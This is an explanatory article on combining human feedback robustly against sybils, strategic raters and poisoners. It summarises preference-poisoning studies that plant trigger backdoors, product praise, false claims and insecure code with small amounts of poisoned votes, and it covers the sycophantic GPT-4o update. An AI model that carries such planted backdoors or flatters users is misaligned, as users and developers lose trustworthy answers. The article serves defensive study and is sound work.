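# Robust aggregation of human feedback against coordinated, fake or malicious contributors

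## How human feedback is pooled, and who may try to distort it

Robust aggregation of human feedback is the study of how to combine many people's judgments so that a minority of false or hostile ones cannot move the result far. It matters for artificial intelligence because developers train language models on what people say they prefer, and public leaderboards rank models by popular vote. A contributor is any person or account whose ratings, votes or comparisons enter the pool. An aggregation rule is the procedure that turns those judgments into one score, ranking or model.

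### Forms of feedback

Much of the feedback used to train language models consists of pairwise comparisons. A contributor reads two responses to the same prompt and marks the better one, and the responses and label form a preference pair. OpenAI trained InstructGPT, a predecessor of ChatGPT, on such pairs. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) reported that they hired about 40 contractors after a screening test and had them rank four to nine responses at a time. A ranking of K responses contains K(K − 1)/2 pairs, so a ranking of nine yields 36.

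Members of the public also supply comparisons. On Chatbot Arena, a website now called Arena, a visitor types a prompt, reads answers from two unnamed models, and picks the better one, calls it a tie or rejects both. The site reveals the models' names only after the vote, as *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) explains. The votes feed a widely cited leaderboard.

Chatbot users can also react to a single response with a thumbs up, a thumbs down or an emoji. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, trained a model on the heart-shaped "Love" reactions that users of Meta's assistant leave on about 0.1% of its messages. To get enough positive examples, they raised the share of Love reactions a hundredfold, to 10% of the training data, which gives the few users who react outsized influence.

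Other systems collect numerical ratings, such as a harm rating from 0 to 100 or a score from 1 to 7 for overall quality, which the InstructGPT contractors also gave for evaluation. Still others collect votes on short texts, as in Community Notes, where users of the social network X rate whether a note attached to a post is helpful.

These pools differ in who can join. An attacker would find it hard to get many people into a group of forty screened contractors, but a public website accepts votes from anyone.

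### From comparisons to a trained model

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model towards responses that people judge to be better. Developers start with a model that has learned to predict text and train it further on example answers that people have written. Contributors then compare responses from this model. The developers use these comparisons to fit a reward model, which predicts, as a single number, how highly people would rate a response to a given prompt. Finally, the language model answers new prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and an optimisation algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely.

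Since the reward model is imperfect, this last stage can drive the language model towards answers that score well and are bad. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for drifting away from the starting model. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, write the quantity to maximise as

average of r(x, y) − τ · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

where r(x, y) is the reward for response y to prompt x, π is the model in training, π_ref is the starting model, KL measures how far the two models' probabilities diverge, and τ sets the strength of the penalty.

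The bridge from labels to rewards is the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for contests between two items:

P(A preferred to B) = exp(r_A) / (exp(r_A) + exp(r_B))

Suppose response A has reward 2 and response B has reward 1. Since exp(2) is about 7.39 and exp(1) is about 2.72, the probability that A wins is 7.39 / (7.39 + 2.72), or about 0.73, so A should win about 73 of 100 comparisons. Rewards of 12 and 11 would give the same result, because only the difference between the rewards matters. According to Arena's *FAQ*, the same formula turns visitors' votes into model rankings.

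Direct preference optimization (DPO) reaches a similar end without a separate reward model. The penalised objective above has an exact solution, in which the best model gives each response a probability proportional to π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/τ). Turned around, the equation expresses the reward through the model's own probabilities:

r(x, y) = τ · log(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)) + a term that depends only on the prompt

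The last term is the same for both responses in a pair, so it cancels from the gap. Developers can put the log-ratios directly into the Bradley-Terry formula and adjust the language model until it predicts the labels. For example, if τ is 0.5 and training has doubled the probability of A and halved that of B, the reward gap is 0.5 · log 4, or 0.69. The predicted chance that people prefer A is then two in three. DPO is simpler to run than RLHF, but it offers no extra protection against bad labels because it fits the same formula to the same pairs.

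### Every label counts the same

In both methods, fitting means choosing the rewards that make the observed labels most probable. For n preference pairs, the standard recipe maximises

(1/n) · Σ log σ(r(winner) − r(loser)), with σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z))

Each label has weight 1/n regardless of who gave it, so a contributor with 500 labels has 500 times the weight of a contributor with one.

For example, if 60 of 100 contributors prefer A to B, the best-fitting gap r_A − r_B is log(60/40), about 0.41. If someone then registers 20 more accounts that all vote for B, the tally becomes 60 to 60 and the gap falls to zero. Another ten accounts voting for B bring the gap to log(60/70), about −0.15, and B ranks above A even though none of the original 100 contributors changed their minds.

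Developers do reweight the data, but for other reasons. Ouyang and colleagues averaged over the pairs within each ranking, so that a ranking of nine responses counted no more than a ranking of four. *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading* (2026) corrects Arena votes for how often each pair of models appears. It could not correct for who voted, because the dataset omits voters' identities and one person may have cast several votes. Liu and colleagues point out that the basic formula implies that all contributors share a single preference mechanism. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, call the contributor's identity "hidden context" because it affects the label but the reward model never receives it.

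### Four kinds of bad input

Honest mistakes are the most common kind of error in human feedback. The InstructGPT contractors agreed with each other only 72.6% of the time, even though they had been screened and trained. Filtering out honest error can also change the pooled result. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) examined how consistently contributors applied their own 0–100 harm ratings. The more consistent half rated content about 13 points more harmful than the rest, and removing the inconsistent contributors flipped the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts.

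Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, argues that whether a dissenting label is an error depends on the contributors' role. If they are meant to extend the designers' own judgment to new cases, a label that the designers reject is wrong, but the designers have no such right to overrule contributors who represent the public. People who vote alike because they think alike may look just like an attack in the data.

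Strategic misreporting occurs when a contributor gives false preferences to get the outcome they want. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that standard preference learning gives people a reason to do this. With unlimited data and randomly chosen pairs, the fitted rewards rank responses by Borda count, the average probability that a response beats the others. Suppose three contributors prefer A to B to C, and two prefer B to A to C. Honest labels give A a Borda count of 0.8 (it beats B 60% of the time and C always) and B a count of 0.7, so A wins. If B's two supporters falsely claim to prefer C to A, A's count drops to 0.6 and B's stays at 0.7, so B wins even though A still beats each rival by three votes to two. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) makes the general point that Borda-like rules can pass over an option that wins every head-to-head contest.

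The damage can be much greater in the worst case. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) analyses a method that estimates each contributor's rewards separately and then maximises average welfare. In its example, one strategic contributor makes the resulting model almost arbitrarily bad by overstating a preference about a feature that affects nobody's welfare. This is a worst-case theorem, so it gives little indication of how often such a thing would happen.

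A malicious contributor wants only to do damage or to serve some hidden aim. The technical term is a Byzantine contributor, who may report anything, including the most damaging value. In preference poisoning, an attacker adds or alters training feedback so that the model behaves as the attacker wants. Han and colleagues describe user feedback as "occasionally adversarial". They tried a light filter against labels that punished proper refusals, but it helped little. They kept the adversarial examples in the data and relied on a separate safety reward to counter them.

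The remaining kind is duplicated identity. A sybil is one of several accounts that the same person or organisation secretly runs. Each sybil's labels may look reasonable, but together the accounts let one contributor be counted several times. When every label has equal weight, the number of labels determines the result. Strategic and malicious contributors also have reason to run sybils, since they gain from having more votes.

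### Why coordination matters more than error

Independent errors partly cancel, because some people rate too high and others too low. Suppose each contributor's rating of a response on a 0–100 scale is typically off by 20 points in a random direction. The average of 100 ratings is then typically off by 20/√100, or 2 points, and the average of 10,000 ratings by only 0.2. Now let a tenth of the contributors agree to report 30 points above the true value. They raise the average by 0.1 × 30, or 3 points, in the small pool and in the large one alike. Collecting more ratings cures random error, but it does nothing about a coordinated group that keeps its share. (A coordinated group may consist of real people, sybils or both.)

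Honest contributors can also err in the same direction. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) considers whether working conditions shift many contributors' judgments in this way. A related problem arose without an attack in April 2025, when OpenAI updated GPT-4o with an added reward signal from users' thumbs up and thumbs down. The model became markedly sycophantic, and the company began withdrawing the update three days later. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), such feedback sometimes favours agreeable answers and probably amplified the sycophancy, along with other changes in the same update.

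### Contamination and breakdown

The contamination fraction, written ε, is the share of the pool that comes from Byzantine contributors. The breakdown point of an aggregation rule is the smallest ε at which these contributors can move its result arbitrarily far.

The ordinary mean has the lowest possible breakdown point. Suppose nine contributors rate a response 6 and the tenth reports any number y. The mean is then (54 + y)/10, so the tenth contributor can raise it to 100 by reporting 946, or to any other value by changing y. A single contributor can do this in a pool of any size n, so the breakdown point is 1/n, which shrinks towards zero as the pool grows. The median can't be moved arbitrarily far until about half the reports are bad.

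Real rating scales have end points, which limit how far one contributor can move the mean. On a scale from 1 to 7, the lowest rating the tenth contributor can give is 1, which lowers the mean from 6 to 5.5. The mean does not break down in the strict sense, but a coordinated minority that makes up a fraction ε of contributors can still shift it by up to ε times the width of the scale. That may be enough to change which of two closely rated items ranks higher.

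A preference label can only be "A" or "B", but the rewards fitted to such labels have no natural limit. If a pair has a single label, the data become ever more probable as the gap between the two rewards grows, so the best fit is an infinite gap. Siththaranjan and colleagues add a penalty on large rewards for cases like this. The penalty keeps the gap finite, but the one person who voted still determines which option gets the higher reward.

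### What a claim of robustness must specify

A claim that an aggregation rule is robust means little unless it specifies what share of the contributors is bad, what they can see and what they can submit.

The hostile share should be reported with what it is a share of. Some guarantees concern a fraction of the samples and others a number of people, and these measures can differ when a few accounts do most of the labelling. A figure for the whole pool can also hide a much larger hostile share on individual items. If 10 of 1,000 contributors are hostile, ε is 1%, but if those 10 and only 10 honest contributors rate the same item, half of its ratings are hostile.

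The more contributors can see, the more precisely they can distort the feedback. Arena hides model names, which makes it harder to favour a chosen model as long as the answers do not reveal which model wrote them. Kleine Buening and colleagues define a strategyproof rule as one under which no contributor can gain by misreporting, no matter what the others have reported. This definition covers even a contributor who knows all the other reports.

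The narrowest assumption about what bad contributors can submit is that they only flip labels on pairs someone else chose. Kleine Buening and colleagues cite two earlier analyses of that case and a third, by Mandal and colleagues, in which the attacker can also alter the responses being compared. Arena visitors write their own prompts but do not choose the models. The InstructGPT developers drew most of their prompts from customers and accepted at most 200 from any one user ID, which limited how much of the prompt pool a single account could fill.

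## How far a small group can shift a model trained on pooled preferences

Researchers study preference poisoning by planting false feedback in a training set, training a model on the mixture and checking whether the planted behaviour appears. Their estimates of how much false feedback an attacker needs range from about 100 votes to a quarter of a dataset of more than 40,000 comparisons. The estimates differ mostly because the experiments varied in what the attacker could control, how the developers trained the model and what the attacker wanted it to do. In every experiment below, the researchers simulated the attack rather than targeting a live product, and they trained models with at most 13 billion parameters.

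### Corrupting the reward model is the easy part

An early experiment on full RLHF tested a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when a hidden trigger is in the prompt. In *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback*, Rando and Tramèr (2023) imagined an attacker who works as a hired annotator, writes harmful prompts that contain the trigger, and marks the more harmful of two answers as better. They simulated this by altering part of a set of about 42,500 comparisons that Anthropic had collected to teach models harmlessness, then trained Llama 2 models with 7 and 13 billion parameters.

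A 7B reward model trained on clean data gave the safer answer the higher score in 73% of test pairs. Altering only 212 comparisons, 0.5% of the data, reduced this to 42.5% when the trigger was present, so the model favoured the harmful answer more often than not. With 5% of the data poisoned, the figure was 28%. Accuracy on ordinary prompts held up even with 10% poisoned, so a developer who ran the usual tests would have seen nothing wrong.

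The language model was much harder to corrupt. After reinforcement learning, the backdoor appeared only when the attacker had poisoned about 5% of the comparisons, or roughly 2,100. At that level, the trigger drew harmful answers even on topics that the poisoned data did not cover. The attacker's labels affect reinforcement learning only indirectly, through the reward model that scores the language model's new answers. Rando and Tramèr thought that poisoning 5% would probably be impractical for a real attacker. They also assumed, in the attacker's favour, that developers would reuse the attacker's prompts during reinforcement learning and would not check any labels.

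In *Best-of-Venom*, Baumgärtner, Gao and colleagues (2024) gave the attacker more control by letting it add whole preference pairs, including the text of the responses, to a public dataset. The attacker wants the trained model to praise or criticise a chosen company or group, without needing a trigger. The researchers added 2,000 pairs to about 44,000 of Anthropic's comparisons (4.6%), and 3,500 pairs to 349,000 comparisons derived from votes on Reddit (1%). For the reinforcement learning stage, they had an 11B model write 32 answers to each prompt, trained it on the answer that the reward model scored highest, and repeated the process twice.

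The experiments covered six targets, each with praise and with criticism, on both datasets. Of these 24 attacks, 18 succeeded, which meant that the desired mentions became more frequent from round to round and reached at least 10% of answers. Ten of the twelve attempts to plant praise ended with the target praised in at least 95% of answers. A developer would almost certainly notice this, because the model would mention a soft drink, for example, regardless of the question. Criticism was harder to plant, and in five of the twelve attempts it appeared in at most 3% of answers.

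The poison worked best when it reached both the example answers and the reward model. When the team used a clean reward model to choose among the poisoned language model's answers, it selected few that mentioned the target until most of the available answers did. The attack succeeded whenever the language model mentioned the target in more than 5.3% of its answers before reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning amplifies what the model sometimes writes anyway, as long as the reward model scores it highly. Baumgärtner and colleagues therefore suggest taking the example answers and the comparisons from different sources.

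### Fewer pairs, if the attacker can choose them

DPO has no separate reward model, so poisoned pairs act on the language model directly. In *Is Poisoning a Real Threat to LLM Alignment?*, Pathmanathan, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) repeated the backdoor test with DPO on the same Anthropic data. They needed to poison 4% to 5% of the data when they chose pairs at random, much as in full RLHF, but only 0.5%, or about 212 pairs, when they chose the pairs that most affected training.

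To find those pairs, the attacker has to train a copy of the model on the clean dataset and score every pair with it. A chatbot user has access to neither the model nor the data, though someone who publishes a dataset for open models might. GPT-4 rated the harmfulness of the poisoned Llama 2 model's answers from 1 to 5. After two passes through the data, the rating was only slightly higher with 212 chosen pairs than with 212 random ones (2.09 versus 1.99). After five passes, the chosen pairs gave a rating of 3.42, well above the random pairs (2.26) and about the same as poisoning 4% of the data at random (3.43). Llama 2's list of most influential pairs had almost no overlap with those of Mistral and Gemma, two other 7B models, so an attacker who guessed wrong about the model would lose most of the benefit.

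The same team also tried to make a model more harmful in general by flipping labels without a trigger, which took far more poisoned data. Flipping 25% of the pairs, chosen for their influence, did about as much damage as flipping 50% at random. When half of all labels are flipped at random, honest and false labels cancel out, so the random attack succeeded only when the data no longer carried any information about harm.

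### An attacker with only prompts and votes

The attackers in those experiments were annotators or data suppliers. An ordinary chatbot user can only write a prompt and vote on the model's answers. In *LLM Hypnosis* (2025, revised 2026), Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues tested whether such a user could still teach a model something false.

The attacker writes prompts that lead the model to give a false statement in some replies and a true one in others, then upvotes the false statement and downvotes the true one. The attacker hopes that training on these votes will make the model more likely to give the false statement when other people ask ordinary questions. Zephyr-7B, the model trained in the study, gave the false statement in 68% of trial replies. GPT-5 gave it in 43%, so such prompts can also elicit the false statement from a stronger model, although nobody trained GPT-5 on the resulting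 votes.

A thumbs up or down concerns a single response, so it does not fit the pairwise formulas of RLHF and DPO. The main experiments used Kahneman-Tversky optimization (KTO), which learns from single votes. For each vote it tries to make the following quantity small:

1 − σ(f · β · (r − z)), with r = log(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x))

Here f is +1 for an upvote and −1 for a downvote, r measures how much more likely the response has become since training began, z measures how far the model as a whole has drifted from its starting point, and β is a constant. Training therefore makes upvoted responses more likely and downvoted ones less likely. As in DPO, the formula does not include the voter's identity.

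The team simulated the votes with a script and mixed 200 poisoned items with 1,800 from UltraFeedback, a public dataset that stood in for honest users. They tested the trained model on questions with two answers, one true and one false. On questions about an invented animal, the model chose the false answer 5% of the time before the attack and 51% or 65% of the time afterwards, depending on how the attacker had worded the prompts. For comparison, the team also put the false answers directly into the training data, which no ordinary user could do, and the figure rose to 97%.

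A model guessing at random between two answers would pick the false one half the time, so the 51% result means the votes removed the model's preference for the truth without creating a clear preference for the falsehood. The effect was stronger for false financial news, where the model chose the false headlines 34% of the time before the attack and 81% afterwards. Its scores on a general knowledge test stayed about the same.

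The attack was much weaker when the model had to write its own answers, except in the case of insecure code. With 200 poisoned items in 2,000, the model left out a standard security check on web connections in 60% of its coding answers. The claims about the invented animal and the financial news never appeared in open answers in pools of 1,000 to 5,000 items, with up to 40% of the items poisoned. In a preliminary test with 5,000 poisoned items out of 10,000, the falsehood appeared in 16% of answers. Hillel and colleagues suggest that votes can more easily tilt a model towards something it can already do than make it contradict what it has learned.

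### Learning a preference without acting on it

Hillel and colleagues also ran the invented-animal attack with DPO and the same 200 poisoned items. They report 11% for the two-answer questions and 5% for open answers, but do not make clear whether the 11% is the rate at which the model chose the false claim or the rise in that rate. They call the effects comparable to those under KTO, but on either reading 11% is far below KTO's 51% to 65%.

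A more recent experiment helps explain why DPO might blunt an attack. In *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks*, Wu, Hong and colleagues (2026) studied attackers who publish training data that raises a model's benchmark scores while planting a backdoor. In most of their tests, they trained models to copy poisoned examples directly, and the planted behaviour appeared in 82% to 100% of new cases. In a smaller test, they used DPO with 10% poisoned pairs, which taught the model to express a negative view of AI whenever a prompt touched on it.

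The models learned the poisoned pairs almost perfectly. The 2.8B model Pythia gave the attacker's preferred response the higher probability in 6.5% of the poisoned pairs before training and 98.7% after. For the 7B model Qwen2.5, the share rose from 1.3% to 99.6%. Yet on new prompts, Pythia expressed the negative view only 30% of the time and Qwen2.5 only 7%, up from 1% for both before the attack. Wu and colleagues ran each configuration once, so the exact percentages could differ in a repeat.

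They suggest that the cause may be that DPO optimises the gap between two responses. Suppose the attacker's response starts with a probability of 1 in 10,000 and the rejected response with 1 in 100. Training can satisfy the label by lowering the rejected response to 1 in a million and leaving the attacker's response unchanged. The model now ranks the attacker's response above the rejected one, as 100 times more likely, but still writes it only once in 10,000 answers. Developers checking whether poisoning has worked therefore need to look at what the model writes, because its rankings can overstate the damage.

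The table sets the main results side by side.

| Experiment | What the attacker controlled | Poisoned items | Model and training | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rando and Tramèr | Prompts and labels | 212 (0.5%) | Llama 2 7B, reward model only | Accuracy with the trigger fell from 73% to 42.5% |
| Rando and Tramèr | Prompts and labels | About 2,100 (5%) | Llama 2 7B and 13B, full RLHF | Backdoor worked on unseen topics |
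| Baumgärtner and colleagues | Whole pairs, including the responses | 2,000 (4.6%) or 3,500 (1%) | FLAN-T5 11B, RLHF | 18 of 24 attacks succeeded |
| Pathmanathan and colleagues | Triggers and labels, with access to the model | 212 (0.5%) | Llama 2 7B, DPO | Harm rating of 3.42 out of 5, against 2.26 for random pairs |
| Pathmanathan and colleagues | Labels, with access to the model | About 10,600 (25%) | Mistral 7B, DPO | More harmful answers in general, without a trigger |
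| Hillel and colleagues | Prompts and votes | 200 (10%) | Zephyr 7B, KTO | Choice of a false claim rose from 5% to 51–65% |
| Hillel and colleagues | Prompts and votes | 100 (1%) | Zephyr 7B, KTO | Choice of false financial news rose from 34% to 73% |
| Hillel and colleagues | Prompts and votes | 200 (10%) | Zephyr 7B, KTO | Insecure code in 60% of open answers |
| Hillel and colleagues | Prompts and votes | 200 (10%) | Zephyr 7B, DPO | 11% on two-answer questions, 5% in open answers |
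| Wu and colleagues | Whole pairs, including the responses | 10% | Pythia 2.8B and Qwen2.5 7B, DPO | Planted view in 30% and 7% of answers to new prompts |

### Share or count

A larger pool is harder to attack if the attack's success depends on the share of poisoned items, because the attacker has to add more of them as the pool grows. But if success depends on the number of poisoned items, a hundred hostile votes are as dangerous among a million as among a thousand.

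Hillel and colleagues trained models on different amounts of poisoned and clean data about financial news, and found that an attack's success depended mainly on the number of poisoned items. The effect became statistically significant at 100 poisoned items. When those 100 were mixed with 10,000 clean items, the model still chose the false headlines 73% of the time. They cite *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025), which reached a similar conclusion. That paper studies poisoned text in a training corpus, not preference votes, so it supports the idea only by analogy.

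Rando and Tramèr concluded instead that the share of poisoned data matters more than the number of poisoned prompts seen in training. Two passes of reinforcement learning with 3% of the data poisoned gave a weaker backdoor than one pass with 5%, even though the two passes included more poisoned prompts in total (equivalent to 6% of the dataset). But the second pass repeated the same prompts rather than adding different ones, so this is weak evidence that the number matters less.

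The remaining experiments do not settle the matter. Baumgärtner and colleagues succeeded with a poisoned share of 1% in one dataset and 4.6% in another, but the datasets differed in many ways besides size. Wu and colleagues kept the share of poisoned pairs at 10% in their DPO test and did not vary the size of the pool. Only Hillel and colleagues held the amount of poisoned data fixed while varying the amount of clean data, and they tested at most 100 clean items per poisoned one.

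A rough calculation shows how both views could be right. In one pass through the data, the training algorithm meets every item once, and each item nudges the model by a small amount. Adding more items makes the pass longer but does not make any single nudge smaller. So 100 poisoned items that all push in the same direction give a combined push of 100 units, however large the pool is. What matters is how hard the honest items push back. If there are h honest items and each pushes back by c units on average, m poisoned items win when

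m > c · h

When honest feedback has nothing to do with the attacker's target, c is close to zero and a small number of poisoned items is enough in a pool of any size. If honest feedback regularly contradicts the attacker, c is substantial and the number of poisoned items has to grow in step with the pool, so success depends on their share of the pool. This account leaves out a good deal, including that real training algorithms rescale their steps and that an item has less effect once the model has learned it. But it matches the explanation Hillel and colleagues give for their result, that clean feedback on other subjects does little to cancel a consistent push on one.

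### Whether one user is enough

*LLM Hypnosis* states that a single user can cause lasting changes to a shared model. If the model gives the false statement in 43% to 68% of replies, a user needs roughly 150 to 230 prompts to get 100 replies containing it to upvote. At two minutes a prompt, this takes about five to eight hours.

It is less clear whether enough of those votes would reach the training set. Suppose a chatbot collects a million votes and its developers train on a random sample of 10,000. One user's 100 votes would contribute one item to the sample on average. To get 100 items into it, the attacker would have to cast about 10,000 votes, or 1% of the total, which is more than one person could easily do by hand and would probably require many accounts. Under random sampling, the attacker's influence therefore depends on their share of all votes rather than the number they cast.

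Other ways of preparing the data could help the attacker. When developers boost a rare kind of vote, as Han and colleagues did with "Love" reactions, they multiply hostile votes of that kind by the same factor. A limit on votes per account protects the model only if it is tight. A limit of 200, which InstructGPT used for prompts per user, would let one account cast every vote in a 100-vote attack.

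The claim about a single user is therefore plausible for a small service that trains on every vote it receives. For a large service, the claim depends on the assumption that 100 votes would still work when honest votes outnumber them by far more than 100 to 1. Hillel and colleagues did not test this assumption. They also note that commercial systems may have safeguards that outside researchers cannot examine.

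### Why narrow targets are cheap and broad ones dear

The inequality above also explains why the number of hostile votes an attack needs depends so much on its aim. Suppose the pool contains 100,000 honest votes, and a poisoned vote and an honest vote on the same subject have equal influence on the model. Perhaps ten honest votes concern a particular obscure company, so an attacker could plant a claim about it with 11 hostile votes. Making the model ruder to everyone would take more than 50,000, because perhaps half of all honest votes reward politeness to some degree. In practice, even the obscure claim would take more than 11 votes, because the model's existing knowledge and the penalty for drifting from the starting model also resist the change.

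In experiments, narrow attacks needed less poisoned data than broad ones. Rando and Tramèr found that a backdoor limited to prompts about murder needed 3% of the data and had little effect on other topics, whereas one that worked on every harmful topic needed 5%. Pathmanathan and colleagues found a wider gap between backdoors, which needed 0.5% to 5% of the data, and making the model more harmful without a trigger, which needed 25% to 50%. Honest contributors don't use the attacker's trigger, so their labels don't directly contradict what the attacker teaches the model about it. Without a trigger, the attacker's flipped labels conflict with honest labels on similar prompts.

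Baumgärtner and colleagues changed almost every answer their product-praising models gave by poisoning 1% to 4.6% of the pairs. The attack met little resistance because people who compare two answers to a cooking question almost never have to decide whether a good answer should mention an oil company. The number of answers that change is therefore a poor guide to how hard an attack is, and the amount of honest feedback that bears on the change is a better one.

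Small services and rare subjects are most exposed for the same reason. A language with few users, a minor political party or a little-known medicine may receive only a few honest votes, and the developers may have no test that covers it. Scores on general tests stayed steady in these experiments, so an attack on such a subject would probably not change the average quality of the model's answers.

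### A shift without an attacker

OpenAI attributed the sycophantic GPT-4o update in part to users' thumbs up and thumbs down, which suggests that votes can affect a deployed model's general manner. Ordinary users tended to favour agreeable answers, so the change didn't require a small group, which could hardly have produced it given how hard it is to shift a model's behaviour broadly. In terms of the inequality, the honest votes pushed in the same direction as the unwanted behaviour.

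The case is limited as evidence about poisoning. OpenAI had made other changes in the same update, so nobody can say how much of the sycophancy came from the votes. The case also doesn't show how many votes an attacker would have needed. It does show that users' votes can affect a public model's behaviour outside the laboratory, and that developers can release a harmful change before they notice it.

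Honest feedback can have biases other than sycophancy. In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) studied users' replies to chatbot answers in two large public collections of conversations. The prompts that led to praise were slightly more toxic than randomly chosen ones, and on reading them the team found that users often praised a model for not refusing an improper request. They also found that training a model towards praised answers and away from criticised ones can make it worse. Removing every fake account from such data would not remove this bias, because it comes from users who meant what they wrote.

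## Fake identities: how one person becomes many contributors

Many attacks on pooled feedback need more votes than one person can easily cast by hand. An attacker can recruit helpers, but opening extra accounts and voting from all of them is often easier. Defenders can make extra accounts harder to get, or choose an aggregation rule that still works when some accounts are fake.

### What Douceur proved

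The classic analysis of sybils, Douceur's *The Sybil Attack* (2002), studied peer-to-peer networks, in which strangers' computers store files or do calculations for one another. Such a network guards against a bad computer by giving the same job to several computers, but this fails if one operator secretly runs all of them.

Douceur asked whether a participant that knows the others only through messages can tell that two of them are distinct. Without a trusted authority, the participant can test newcomers directly or let members it has already accepted vouch for them. He proved that both methods have serious limits.

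A direct test of whether identities belong to different people has to demand something that one participant could not do alone, such as solving two hard puzzles in the time it takes to solve one. An attacker with ρ times the resources of the weakest honest participant can therefore present ρ identities. For example, if the test is easy enough for an old laptop, someone with the computing power of 50 such laptops can pass as 50 participants. This limit holds only if everyone takes the test at once. Otherwise, the attacker can reuse the same machine to create any number of identities.

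Vouching has the same weaknesses. Suppose the network admits anyone whom q members vouch for. Once the attackers hold q identities, they can vouch for as many fakes as they like. If honest members run their tests at different times, even a single attacker with the weakest machine can show a different identity to each group of q members. With 10,000 honest members and q = 10, the attacker gets 1,000 identities.

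These results assume that no central authority certifies identities, but Douceur noted that many systems implicitly depend on one. For example, a network that recognises members by their internet addresses relies on the organisation that allocates the addresses, and the network can become less secure if that organisation changes how it allocates them.

For human contributors, the scarce resources are usually time and attention. A CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to be easy for people and hard for software, takes a little of both. But one person can solve a hundred of them in a row, just as one machine can pass a hundred tests at different times. To prevent this, a website would need something like an exam that all its users take at the same time.

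Douceur concluded that only a central authority can rule out sybils under realistic conditions. But as *A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack* points out, he offered no method to ensure that the authority gives each person only one identity. In practice, this takes a manual or in-person check, which is slow and expensive for a large system. The authority must also find and cancel lost or stolen identities.

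### The price of an account

Many guarantees for aggregation rules hold only if the hostile share of the pool stays below some limit φ. The rule counts accounts, so the guarantee is only as good as the difficulty of opening more of them. With h honest accounts in the pool, an attacker reaches the limit by adding s accounts, where

s / (h + s) = φ, so s = φh / (1 − φ)

If each extra account costs c, breaking the guarantee costs c · φh / (1 − φ). Suppose a pool has 10,000 honest accounts and its rule is safe as long as fewer than 25% of accounts are hostile. The attacker needs 3,334 accounts, which would cost about $33 at one cent each, $3,334 at a dollar each and $333,400 at $100 each. A rule that tolerated almost 49% hostile accounts would raise the number needed to 9,608, less than three times as many, while raising the price of an account from one cent to a dollar would make the attack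 a hundred times as expensive.

Douceur expressed the same problem as a share of people. If each attacker can run g identities, a system that tolerates a fraction φ of bad identities tolerates only about φ/g of bad participants. With φ at 25% and g at 50, that is 0.5%. (The exact figure is 0.66%, because the extra identities also enlarge the pool.)

A good check is therefore easy for a person to pass the first time and hard to pass each time after that. Huang, Nasr and colleagues (2025) note in *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* that requiring a login tied to an email address, social media profile or phone number often adds no burden for honest users, since they already have one. An attacker has to obtain a new one for every account.

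### Checking who is behind an account

A website that uses phone or payment checks in effect relies on phone companies and banks to verify identity. The checks work only if these companies don't issue numbers and cards so freely that attackers can get them cheaply in bulk. They also shut out people who share a phone, have no bank card or don't want to give personal details. They may even change the feedback itself, since Huang and colleagues warn that people may use a site differently when they are no longer anonymous.

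Invitation systems rely on members to invite only real people. A limit on invitations does little by itself, because fake members can send invitations too. If each account may invite three others, one attacker can create three fakes, which invite nine more, and the tenth round alone adds 59,049. The system therefore has to reduce the trust it passes on at each step or penalise members who vouch for fakes. Tournesol, a platform where volunteers compare videos, uses vouching to decide how much say a contributor gets. Invitations also shut out honest newcomers who don't know any members.

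Social-graph defences use the whole network of links between accounts. They assume that an attacker can create any number of fakes and link them to one another, but can persuade only a few honest people to link to them. SybilGuard (2006) was an early system built on this idea. In a simple version of such a defence, trust spreads along links from an account known to be honest, and each link can carry enough trust to admit ten accounts. An attacker who has tricked 20 honest people into linking to a fake can then get at most 200 fakes admitted, however many they create.

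The limit is only useful if honest people are careful about whom they link to. If 5,000 of them accept requests from strangers, the system could admit 50,000 fakes. The system also treats a small honest community with few outside links much like a cluster of sybils. People who rate chatbot answers usually have no links to one another, so the developer would have to import a graph from somewhere else.

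A personhood credential is a digital credential that lets someone prove to a website that they are a real person without revealing their name. In *Personhood Credentials*, Adler, Hitzig and colleagues (2024) proposed that a trusted issuer, such as a government, give each person at most one. The website can recognise a second registration with the same credential, but it can't work out what the holder does on other sites. World, a project that scans people's irises, issues a credential of this general kind.

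This comes close to the authority Douceur had in mind, and it depends on the issuer never giving one person two credentials. It shuts out people who can't get the necessary documents or refuse to have their bodies scanned, unless another issuer accepts them. The credential also can't show who is making the decisions, since its holder may rent it out or vote as instructed. Huang and colleagues similarly observe that, in online voting generally, an attacker with enough money can hire real people.

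### When software answers like a person

Someone faking a contributor has to open an account and then make it behave plausibly. The second step used to take human effort. Survey companies relied on this when they added attention checks, questions that a careless person or a simple program would get wrong.

Language models can now do much of this work. In *The potential existential threat of large language models to online survey research*, published in *PNAS*, Westwood (2025) built an AI agent that answered online surveys in the role of an invented person. It passed nearly all standard attention checks. The study didn't measure how many respondents in real surveys are AI agents, but it means that plausible answers are no longer good evidence that a person gave them.

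The same goes for preference labels, which are easier to fake than survey answers. A survey respondent must keep an age, a job and a set of opinions consistent over many questions, whereas a contributor comparing two chatbot answers only has to pick one. As checks on behaviour get weaker, developers have to depend more on identity checks and rules that tolerate some fakes.

### Extra votes for the status quo

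One such rule favours the status quo so that fake voters cannot force a change. In *Sybil-Resilient Social Choice with Partial Participation*, Meir, Shapiro and colleagues (2020) analysed a vote between a proposal and the status quo. Their rule adds imaginary votes for the status quo, equal to a fraction τ of the votes cast, and then decides by simple majority.

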